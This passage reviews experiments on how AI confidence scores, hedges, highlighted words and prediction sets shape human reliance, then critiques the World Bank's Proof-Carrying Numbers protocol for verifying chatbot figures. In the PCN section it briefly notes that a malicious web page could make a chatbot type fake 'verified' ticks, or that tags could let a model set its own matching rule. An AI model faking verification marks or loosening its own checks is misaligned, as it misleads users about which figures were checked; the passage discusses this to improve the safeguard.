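| Incorrect | 35.7% |

The score changed average reliance by 16 percentage points, although it carried no information about correctness in this set. Participants still distinguished well between right and wrong verdicts, probably by reading the evidence. Each claim came with two documents that they could open on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. They reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the certainty score in 31%. The experiment has no measure of final accuracy, because people who chose more research did not go on to do any.

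Users who have seen how often an AI is right may give less weight to its stated confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that stated confidence affects whether people believe an AI's answer is correct, but observed accuracy has a stronger effect on whether they accept the answer.

### Pharmacists and a pill-recognition system

In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), 30 licensed American pharmacists checked images of filled medicine bottles against reference images. An AI recommended accepting or rejecting each of 100 bottles. Half the pharmacists also saw an uncertainty plot. The software had identified each pill 50 times, with small random changes to the model, and the plot showed the spread of the 50 resulting probabilities.

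The AI was right 82% of the time. It approved 60 correctly filled bottles and rejected 22 wrongly filled ones, but it also rejected 16 correct bottles and approved two wrong ones. After each bottle, the pharmacists learned the truth and rated their trust in the AI.

By the end of the session, participants who saw the plot trusted the AI more than those who didn't. This difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), but a two-sided test would have given p of about 0.07. Average trust over the whole session was 76.9 out of 100 with the plot and 70.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

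Trust also changed more among pharmacists who saw the plot. It rose more when the AI approved a correct bottle, usually with a solid green bar, and fell more when the AI approved a wrong one. When the AI correctly rejected a wrong bottle, trust rose among pharmacists without the plot but fell among those with it. In 16 of those 22 cases the plot showed a wide spread, so the pharmacists seem to have trusted the system less because it showed uncertainty about a correct answer.

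Some participants found it useful that the plot made them hesitate. "As soon as the uncertainty plot became red and yellow, I slowed down," one said. But the AI apparently approved the two wrong bottles with high certainty, so the plot gave no reason to slow down in the cases that mattered most. Kim and colleagues did not analyse accuracy or speed, so the higher trust does not show whether the plot would keep wrong pills from patients.

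### When the stated confidence is wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten practice photographs without feedback, only about a quarter of those with a miscalibrated AI noticed that its confidence didn't match its accuracy.

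In a second experiment, 126 other people learned before the practice round whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also got feedback on each practice answer. This time, about three-quarters of those whose AI was underconfident or overconfident recognised that it was miscalibrated. The table covers the 30 photographs shown after practice, when nobody got feedback.

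| | Stated confidence averages 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice adopted, users not told | 40.5% | 57.0% | 69.6% |
| AI advice adopted, users told | 44.9% | 58.8% | 46.1% |
| Gain in accuracy, users not told | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy, users told | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

Without AI, people were right about 65% of the time on these photographs. With well-calibrated confidence, they would therefore have reached about 77%, which is better than either they or the AI did alone. This was evidently because they knew some things about these cities that the AI did not, unlike the generalist in the example above. Miscalibration in either direction lowered their accuracy by about five points.

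Telling users that the AI was overconfident improved their accuracy only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance. They followed its wrong advice less often, by about ten percentage points on the researchers' measure, but they also rejected its correct advice more often, by about seven points. Ideally, they would have subtracted ten points from each confidence score and otherwise trusted the AI as before, because its answers were as good as ever. Instead, they trusted the answers less too. Users received the warning and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

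Li and colleagues defined calibration by averages alone. Fregosi and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting confidence as calibrated only if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them, with its confidence labelled high, medium or low. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after calibrated advice and by 2 after miscalibrated advice. Some of that gap may be due to the puzzles themselves, because everyone saw them in the same order and the calibrated and miscalibrated labels appeared on different puzzles. Real systems also can't assign confidence according to whether each answer is right, so their labels would probably raise accuracy by less than 20 points.

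### Lists of possible answers

A longer list signals more doubt but also gives the user alternatives to consider. To separate the two effects, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object shown for a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. Some had no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a prediction set that was longer when the model was less certain. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, between 92% and 98% of the time depending on the task, and participants knew the rate.

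People were more accurate with the prediction sets than with the fixed lists in all three tasks. On the Reddit comments, they got 59.1% right with prediction sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. But the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, and it was also more accurate than the assisted people at classifying names. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. Long sets tended to appear on items that people without help also found hard, so these were often cases where users had little to add.

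Participants with prediction sets chose an answer from the set 92% to 99% of the time, so their average reliance was close to the stated rates. This doesn't show that they could tell which sets contained the correct answer.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that the benefit depends on how familiar the images are to the model. Each of their 600 participants labelled 16 images, some of which the researchers had distorted with blur, snow or frost. On easy distorted images, people were right 89.6% of the time with the model's top answer and its confidence score, but 79.5% with a prediction set. On hard ones, the order changed:

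| Help shown | Hard images with shorter sets (about 30 labels) | Hard images with longer sets (about 91 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer with score | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten answers with scores | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

People did worse with a single answer and a poorly calibrated score than with no help. The shorter sets of labels nearly doubled their accuracy, perhaps because they usually included the right one, while the longer sets made no difference. Neither this experiment nor the one by Cresswell and colleagues used numerical answers or professionals. The results apply more directly to lists of drugs or diagnoses than to a range of growth rates.

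### Whether admitting uncertainty costs public trust

Statisticians and journalists sometimes leave out ranges for fear that readers will trust the number less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, using figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. One experiment ran on the BBC News website, and another was a preregistered replication with a national sample. Readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less. Most of that drop came from verbal statements of uncertainty rather than numerical ranges.

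Doubts about the evidence behind a figure affect trust more than a range does. They call the whole figure into question, whereas a range implies that someone has measured the error. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues reported three experiments with 6,489 people in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making in a public health context* (2022). When they described the quality of the evidence as low or uncertain, people trusted the information less and used it less in their decisions. Describing the quality as high made little difference compared with not mentioning it.

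These experiments measured trust in published statistics and scientific claims, so people may respond differently to a range from a chatbot. They also do not show whether readers became better at telling reliable numbers from unreliable ones. A small loss of trust is not harmful if the number had looked more certain than it was when shown without a range.

At work, a range can also make people less sure of themselves. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants were less confident in their decisions when forecasts came with a display of uncertainty, although earlier studies of prediction intervals had found the opposite. Adding the forecasts' track record did not significantly restore their confidence. But participants' confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task, so a manager who judged the display by staff confidence would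 learn little about the quality of the schedules.

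## Hedging words and highlighted text in chatbot answers

A chatbot can also show uncertainty within its sentences. It can hedge, as in "I'm not sure, but the margin seems to be 14.2%", or colour the words and numbers most likely to be wrong. If two of an answer's ten figures are doubtful, these signals can direct a reader to them, which a single confidence percentage for the whole answer can't do. But both signals depend on the accuracy of the underlying uncertainty estimate, and readers rarely see where that estimate came from.

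### Where the estimate comes from

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and numbers. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and developers with access to these probabilities can use them as confidence scores. They can also ask the model how confident it is, or put the same question to it ten times and count the matching answers. If seven of the ten answers are 14.2%, that figure gets a score of 70%. Software then turns the score into words or colours, for example by adding "I'm not sure" to answers that score below 40%, or by shading numbers that score below 50% in red.

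Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared these methods on 23 versions of small and medium-sized open models. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched the models' accuracy best, followed by agreement across ten answers, hedges and stated percentages. When some of the models answered without seeing the options, hedges did slightly better than token probabilities, but neither did well. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 49 percentage points for hedges and 54 for token probabilities.

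The results differ because the probabilities measure different things. In a multiple-choice question, the four options share the probability, so a high score means that one answer was more likely than the other three. In ordinary text, the score also reflects how natural the wording is, and Terranova and colleagues call it a signal of fluency.

### Why a probable digit can be wrong

In the earlier example, the company's filing gives a margin of 12.4%. A chatbot could correctly write "12.4%", "about 12%" or "roughly an eighth of revenue". Because the model divides probability among these wordings, the one it writes may get a low score and a red highlight even though it is correct.

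A wrong digit can also get a very high score. If the chatbot has added back the restructuring charge and written "71 divided by 500 is", it will almost certainly continue with 14.2%, because the mistake came earlier, when it used 71 instead of 62. An outdated figure can score highly too, if so many web pages repeat it that the model reproduces it almost every time.

Asking the same question repeatedly doesn't solve this, because a model can make the same mistake ten times. It is also awkward for forecasts, where a developer has to decide whether 7.1% and 7.3% count as the same answer. To avoid the problem of competing wordings, the developer can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability the model assigns to "true" as the score.

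### What readers infer from a chatbot's answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared scores like these with readers' own estimates of whether the answers were right. The scores came from the true-or-false method for trivia questions and from token probabilities for multiple-choice ones. The 301 participants each read an LLM's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

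In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' scores were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer the higher estimate only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions probably explains part of this, because the researchers included many with low scores and the models got only about half of them right.

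In a second experiment, long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) raised readers' confidence more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones raised it more than a bare hedge of about nine words. The extra text did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether it was short or came with step-by-step reasoning, so professionals may be less swayed by longer answers in their own field.

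Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the hedge happened to match the model's confidence score, such as "I'm not sure" with a low score. In this subset, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But no reader used a system that always hedged this way, and people who did might learn to rely on its hedges or start to ignore them.

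Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The hedges could help readers spot doubtful answers, but readers had no better answers to replace them with.

### What "possible" and "likely" mean

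People attach very different probabilities to the same word. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) report in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Context also matters, since people judge "possible" deafness more probable than "possible" insomnia even when the two are equally common. Terranova and colleagues found differences between languages, though they had only seven to ten participants for each. Compared with English speakers, Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher probabilities to the least certain phrases, and Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to the most certain ones.

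The probabilities people assign to opposite words also don't add up to 100%. In the human averages used in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), the values for "likely" and "unlikely" total only 85%. People told that a default is "unlikely" would therefore put the chance of default about 15 percentage points lower than people told that repayment is "likely".

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions of probability. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but generally gave the others higher numbers. This gap may have been larger for negative expressions such as "unlikely", though the evidence was weak. The widest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and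 37 for people.

An LLM could distort figures when it turns words into numbers, if it interprets those words differently than people do. Suppose a lawyer's letter describes a $10 million loss as "possible", and a chatbot enters it in a risk table at 51%. The expected loss is then $5.1 million, compared with $3.7 million at the human average of 37%, and the table doesn't show that the 51% came from the word "possible".

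Models' hedges can also mislead people who take them at face value. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the values that people give to 115 phrases and used those values to convert hedges from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into confidence scores. The scores were better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones in seven of eight tests, but worse than chance in the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school maths problems.

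### How people react to hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each phrase got only about 25 judgements. The gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" may therefore be smaller than it looks.

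*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong, and could also look things up themselves. Some of them saw no hedges, while the rest saw hedges on half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

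People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the AI's answers, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. That alone does not show that first-person hedges work better, since their effects may differ only slightly from those of impersonal hedges.

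The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The hedges probably helped by making people more cautious about an AI that was wrong half the time. With a more accurate AI, the same caution could make people's answers worse.

Microsoft, where most of this research took place, uses first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance. It also warns designers that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells them to test these measures with a product's actual users.

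### Coloured measurements in product answers

An experiment at Microsoft Research comes closer to how people ordinarily use machine-generated figures. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space relative to its length.

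In a first experiment with 90 people, those using an LLM decided in about half the time of those using a search engine and did about as well on ordinary pairs of cars. For one pair, though, the task called for cargo space with the rear seats down, and the LLM often gave the figure for seats up. Only 47% of LLM users chose correctly for that pair, compared with 93% of search engine users. A chatbot might similarly give a real figure for the wrong period, such as last year's margin instead of this year's.

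In a second experiment, 120 people used an LLM, and some saw its measurements highlighted in colour. Measurements with a token probability of 50% or less were red, and in one version the rest were green. On the difficult pair, 26% of people who saw no colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Most people who saw colours made at least two queries, while most of the others decided after one.

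The colours also led people to check more often when the answer was wrong. Among people with colours who began by asking for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second pair, where the LLM was largely reliable, and 15 of 31 did so on the difficult pair. Among people without colours, 2 of 19 did so on each pair.

These conditions favoured highlighting. The researchers had given the LLM the correct measurements for everything except the first query on the difficult pair, so red tended to coincide with errors, and people could get the right number by asking again. In ordinary use, the chatbot might repeat its mistake. Even under these favourable conditions, more than 40% of those who saw colours chose the wrong car.

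The colour of a measurement above 1 also depended only on its whole-number part, so 47.2 was green if the model gave "47" a high probability, even if it gave the decimal part a low one. Ignoring the decimal hardly matters for cargo space, but it does for interest rates, where 4.2% is very different from 4.9%.

### Three ways to show uncertainty in medical answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed markers work better. They gave 192 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions, each with an LLM's answer. Four of the answers were wrong. Before deciding, participants could open links in the answer or search the web. Most had a university degree, and none worked in medicine.

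The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. The first group saw plain answers, and the second saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the reasoning, with an uncertainty percentage for each step. The fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

| | Plain answer | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
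| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, a little under half a question per person. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so people became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people about the answer as a whole. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

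The diagram made people check the AI's answers less, but it did not change how often they agreed with the AI. People who saw the diagram opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the plain group, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The researchers suspect that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. The size of the drop in link use is unclear, because the researchers also report that people with the diagram opened links for 11.8% of right answers and 20.4% of wrong ones, and those rates can't average 31.8%.

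No display improved accuracy. It ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% and was highest with the plain answers, though these differences could be due to chance. The questions were hard enough that checking often failed. One participant reported verifying answers carefully and being very confident in them, but got only half right.

The experiment can't show whether the level of detail caused the differences in behaviour, because the displays also looked very different and used different estimates of uncertainty. The shading came from token probabilities, the bar from a percentage the model gave for the whole answer, and the diagram from adjusted percentages it gave for each step. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own estimation method in practice, and that using one method for all three would have put some displays at a disadvantage. They also checked by hand that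 the displays did not obviously contradict each other.

That makes the experiment a reasonable comparison of three products a company might build, but it doesn't show that shading words is a bad idea in general. Shading helped people choosing cars because red usually marked an error and they could easily get the correct number. In these medical answers, the markers were less reliable and the information was much harder to check.

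### Removing doubtful content or making it vaguer

A system could leave out a doubtful statement instead of marking it. Do and Geyer (2025) note in *Hide or Highlight* that users in an earlier study were confused when an AI highlighted its own likely mistakes, and felt that it should not show them at all. Do and Geyer tested this idea with 148 employees of their own company, IBM.

Each participant read four biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. After each one, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could consult a Wikipedia page. Some saw the original text, and others saw it with either the wrong facts or the right facts highlighted. In two other versions, the researchers replaced the wrong facts with "[..]" or with vaguer statements.

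| | Original | Wrong facts highlighted | Right facts highlighted | Wrong facts removed | Wrong facts made vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements judged correctly | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Perceived correctness (out of 5) | 3.15 | 2.78 | 3.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Opened the Wikipedia page | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |

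People judged more statements correctly when the researchers removed or blurred the wrong facts instead of highlighting them. They also did better than with the original text, but that difference could be due to chance. Trust in the AI rose too, which was reasonable because these texts no longer contained the errors.

But the researchers knew which facts were wrong, because people had already labelled each one, and they corrected the vague versions by hand, so readers could do well by accepting whatever was left. A real system would make some correct facts vague and leave some errors in place, and readers' extra trust could make those errors harder to catch.

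Vagueness is also a bigger problem for someone who needs a number. In Do and Geyer's example, "moving to Paris in 1950" becomes "moving to another country in the 1950s", which is safer because more dates would make it true. Similarly, a chatbot could replace the wrong margin of 14.2% with "between 10% and 20%", which is correct. That may be enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the company is profitable, but an analyst forecasting profit on revenue of $500 million would learn only that it is between $50 million and $100 million.

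The vague answer is useful if it prompts her to check the filing. But if she enters the range's midpoint of 15% instead, her forecast profit will be 21% too high, a larger error than the original wrong figure would have caused. The range may also look like a prediction interval, although its width isn't based on any record of past errors. Leaving a visible gap is probably safer than giving a vague figure, because she can't paste a gap into a forecast.

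In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 young adults, all daily LLM users, to mark anything in long answers that seemed uncertain. Both vague passages and very specific details made them suspicious. A chatbot that makes its figures less precise may therefore lose some readers' trust and gain others'.

### Disclaimers that apply to every answer

Major chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. Because the warning is the same for right and wrong figures, it can lower trust overall but can't show readers which figures to doubt. Lower overall trust can still be useful. A 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues, cited by Villavicencio and colleagues, found that disclaimers about an LLM's limitations can reduce over-trust.

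Many people already know the warning's message, that AI makes mistakes. In the medical experiment, many participants who saw plain answers said this was why they checked them, but the group still agreed with about half of the wrong answers.

Hedges can be more useful than a general warning if they appear mainly on doubtful answers. A chatbot that begins every answer with "it appears" only adds another disclaimer. Some chatbots have hedged too rarely. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedge was on a wrong answer, nearly nine in ten of its wrong answers had none.

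## How a figure earns a verified mark and what the mark guarantees

Hedges and coloured numbers depend on an estimate of how likely a figure is to be wrong. When a figure is copied from a source, software can instead check it against that source. If a chatbot gives a margin of 14.2% and the filing has 12.4%, the figure will fail the check however confident the model was.

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, sets out a protocol that runs this comparison before a chatbot displays a number and marks the numbers that pass. Solatorio works in the World Bank's data group, which publishes official statistics on subjects such as growth and poverty. Chatbots can misquote such statistics even after retrieving the right ones. Solatorio cites an experiment in which an LLM given an altered drug dose sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance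 and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* points out that a chatbot can cite a genuine source and still misstate the number in it.

### From the database to the tick

Solatorio's main example is the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024, which the World Bank puts at 5.7%. When a user asks for this figure, the chatbot first requests it from a database. The database returns a "claim", a record containing an identifier, the indicator (GDP growth), the country, the year, the value, the unit and details such as the version of the data.

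The LLM then writes its answer and wraps the number in a hidden tag that contains the claim's identifier. Solatorio's sample instructions tell the model to do this for every number it takes from the data.

A separate program called the verifier looks up the claim by its identifier before the number appears with a mark. It compares the value in the claim with the number in the answer, using a rule the application set in advance. If the number passes, the interface shows it as verified, with a tick. If it fails, or if no claim has that identifier, the interface shows a warning. If the LLM wrote no tag, the number appears without a mark, even if it is right.

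### The four matching rules

Solatorio defines four rules, and each application's policy determines which of them it accepts. A number needs to satisfy only one accepted rule.

| Rule | A number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | displayed value = stored value | 5.7% passes against 5.7 |
| Rounded | the two values are equal after both are rounded to the same number of decimals | 6% passes against 5.7 at zero decimals |
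| Alias | displayed value × an accepted scale = stored value | "500 million" passes against 500,000,000 |
| Tolerance | the gap between the values is within an allowance, and the text has a word such as "about" | "about 5.5%" passes against 5.7 with an allowance of 0.285 |

The tolerance rule allows a number to differ from the stored value by a fixed amount or a share of that value, whichever is larger. With a fixed amount of 0.1 and a share of 5%, the allowance for a stored value of 5.7 is 0.285, so numbers from 5.415 to 5.985 pass. If an application accepts only this rule, "about 5.5%" gets a tick. A plain "5.5%" gets a warning because it lacks the qualifying word, and "about 6%" gets a warning because it is outside the range.

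### What the protocol guarantees

Every tagged number that matches a retrieved claim under the policy gets a tick, and no other number does. A number gets no tick if it has no tag, its identifier is unknown or the comparison fails. Engineers call this failing closed, because a breakdown in the process leads to a missing tick rather than a false one.

The model also can't mark its own numbers as verified, because the interface takes a number's status only from the verifier. It can write "verified" or a tick symbol in its answer, and a malicious web page could instruct it to do so. The paper's sample code deletes imitation marks only inside the hidden tags, so a tick typed as ordinary text beside an untagged number could still reach the screen. Designers therefore need to strip out such symbols or make the real mark hard to imitate.

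The World Bank's code repository, *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes the protocol as "formally verified", which usually means that a computer has checked a proof. But Solatorio gives proof sketches of a sentence or two, most of which restate how the verifier works. The guarantees follow from the design, but they are only as strong as the matching rules.

### Correct figures that fail and wrong figures that pass

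In Solatorio's demonstration, the database returned Philippine growth as 5.69201612823412. The LLM sensibly rounded this to 5.69%, but the verifier flagged it because the policy required an exact match. Rounding to 5.7% would have failed too. The LLM would have had to print all 14 decimal places to earn the verified mark.

Rounding solves this only if the developer picks the right number of decimals. At two decimals, 5.69% passes but 5.7% fails, because 5.70 does not equal 5.69. At one decimal, both pass. At zero decimals, 6% passes, as Solatorio intends, but so does any figure from 5.5% to just under 6.5%, because they all round to 6, as 5.69 does. An invented 6.4% would therefore be marked as verified, which contradicts Solatorio's conclusion that no fabricated value can be.

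The rule is flawed because it rounds the displayed number as well as the stored one. A safer rule would round only the stored number and require the displayed number to equal the result, so 6% would pass and 6.4% would fail.

Solatorio also argues that loosening a policy never removes a tick. This is true if the developer keeps the old rules and adds new ones, but it can be false if the developer only reduces the number of decimals. For example, 5.46 and 5.54 match at one decimal, because both round to 5.5, but at zero decimals they round to 5 and 6.

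The alias rule has another gap that could be more serious. As written, it passes a number if any accepted scale makes it match the stored value, even if the sentence uses a different scale. Suppose a company's revenue is stored as 500,000,000 and the policy accepts both thousands and millions. If the chatbot writes "$500 thousand" and tags the 500, the number passes, because 500 times a million equals the stored value. Software could prevent this by reading the scale word along with the number.

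Solatorio suggests that the organisations that publish data can choose suitable rules and publish them with it. A provider of clinical doses might demand exact equality, a statistics agency might allow growth rates to be rounded to one decimal, and the publisher of a dataset for journalists might permit "about" within a set allowance. One decimal works well for Philippine growth because it accepts both 5.69% and 5.7% but no error as large as 0.1 percentage points. Solatorio acknowledges that overly strict rules will frustrate users and that overly loose ones will weaken the guarantee.

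This works only if the application enforces the provider's rule. Pkg Stats' *@pcn-js/ui*, which reproduces the instructions for the World Bank's display software, includes an example in which the LLM's tag specifies the rule and the number of decimals. The tag can also specify a tolerance. An application that accepts the tag's settings would let the model set the standard for its own figures, even though the model can't award the mark directly.

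### The right number in the wrong sentence

A claim records its country and year, but the four formulas compare only the displayed value, converted to the claim's unit, with the stored value. So if an LLM writes that Thailand's economy grew by 5.7% in 2024 and tags the number with the Philippine claim, the number gets a tick. The same would happen if it put the Philippine figure for 2024 in a sentence about 2019. The rules therefore can't catch a margin that a chatbot has copied correctly from last year's column when this year's was needed.

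The display software partly remedies this by showing the claim's country, date, source value and matching rule when readers move the pointer over a mark. A reader who did this for the sentence about Thailand would see that the number belongs to the Philippines, but the software doesn't prompt her to check.

In Solatorio's own demonstration, the LLM wrote that Philippine growth in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%", but the database had returned the number as data for 2024, with nothing to indicate that it was a projection. The verifier flagged the number for having too few decimals. Under a rounding rule, the number would have received a tick even though the sentence still called it a projection.

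Units may get less protection in practice than in the formal definition. The paper's sample code saves each claim's value, country, date and indicator, but not its unit. A verifier that used only those records could not distinguish 5 milligrams from 5 grams.

### Calculated figures

The protocol currently covers only single values that exist in a source. A chatbot may correctly calculate the 12.4% margin from the company's revenue and its operating income of $62 million, but the margin can't get a tick if the filing's data contains no claim for it. The margin will appear unmarked if the LLM leaves it untagged. If the LLM tags it with the identifier for operating income, it will appear with a warning, because 12.4 does not match 62 million.

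Solatorio proposes extending the protocol to ratios and totals by having the verifier repeat the calculation from verified inputs. This would catch arithmetic errors but not the unwanted "adjusted" margin of 14.2% in the earlier example, because repeating the calculation from the same inputs would give the same result.

The server that supplies World Bank data to chatbots can itself summarise a series, rank countries or compare them. The World Bank's *Data360 MCP*, which documents the server, recommends using these functions instead of raw data for rankings and comparisons where possible. But according to Pkg Stats' *@pcn-js/data360*, the ready-made package that turns the server's results into claims handles only the function that returns raw data. Unless developers extend the package, a chatbot that follows the recommended method may give a correct average or ranking without a tick.

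### Fidelity and truth

A tick means only that the figure matches the value the chatbot retrieved. Solatorio states that the protocol does not establish that a dataset is true or that a model's reasoning is sound.

Official statistics also change. The figure for Philippine growth comes from the World Development Indicators, a database that the World Bank updates every quarter. According to the Bank's *What's new in the World Development Indicators* (2026), the July 2026 update included revisions as well as new data. If the Bank revises a growth rate after a chatbot retrieves it, the old number still matches the old claim, and an analyst who saved the answer will have a verified figure that is out of date. Recording the data version in each claim lets people trace such a figure, but someone still has to notice that a newer version exists.

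Solatorio suggests that data providers could add digital signatures to their claims. A signature on a World Bank growth estimate, for example, would show that the estimate came from the Bank and that nobody had altered it since, but it would not make the estimate more accurate.

Solatorio expects some users to misread the tick as a guarantee that the whole answer is correct, and says applications must explain what the tick covers. The tick also ties a displayed number to a named data provider, which may hesitate to take part if it fears liability for what a chatbot does with its data.

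### Why correct figures can lack a mark

The verifier checks only the numbers that the LLM has tagged. If the LLM copies a growth rate correctly but doesn't tag it, the reader sees an unmarked number that looks the same as an invented one.

How much readers should doubt an unmarked figure therefore depends on how reliably the model tags figures. Suppose a chatbot produces 100 figures, 90 copied correctly and 10 invented. Suppose also that it never attaches a claim to an invented figure and that the verifier makes no mistakes.

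| Correct figures the model tags | Verified | Unmarked and correct | Unmarked and invented | Share of unmarked figures that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 90% | 81 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100% | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

The chatbot is equally accurate in every row, and every tick is correct. Readers can infer almost nothing from a missing tick when tagging is poor, but can use it to identify every invented figure when tagging is perfect. If an application displays only the warning "treat unmarked numbers with caution", its users can't tell which row applies to them.

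Solatorio recognises that poor tagging could make a system look unreliable even when its figures are correct, and recommends better instructions, extra training or software that forces the model to use the right format. Early experiments suggested that models tag reasonably well, but Solatorio gives no rate. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, similarly asked models to label the source of each factual statement. About 92% of responses from Claude included the labels, compared with 88% from GPT-4 and 85% from open models. These rates count whole responses, so they don't show how often a model that usually adds labels will miss a single number.

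According to the World Bank's post, the system treats a model's failure to follow the protocol as a detectable error. This is true of a wrong identifier, because the reader sees a warning, but a missing tag only leaves the figure without a mark. Developers could search each answer for untagged digits and prompt the model to try again, though they would have to ignore dates, page numbers and similar numbers.

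### The World Bank's software

The World Bank has released the protocol as free software in TypeScript and Python, with an example chat application. It suggests using the protocol for official statistics, financial reports, medical research, legal documents and teaching. A bank could, for instance, check the balances in an AI-written commentary against its own ledger.

The packages' version numbers still begin with 0.1, and outside interest seems small so far. In July 2026, the World Bank's GitHub repository had five stars (bookmarks from users who like a project) and two copies made by other users.

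The Bank also includes the marks as an option in a chatbot that organisations can run on their own data. Its own version, Data360 Chat, answers questions about development statistics, such as income per person in Kenya and Tanzania since 2010. The World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot* documentation explains that a verified badge means a number came from a tool result the reader can trace, and "unverified" means the model answered without one.

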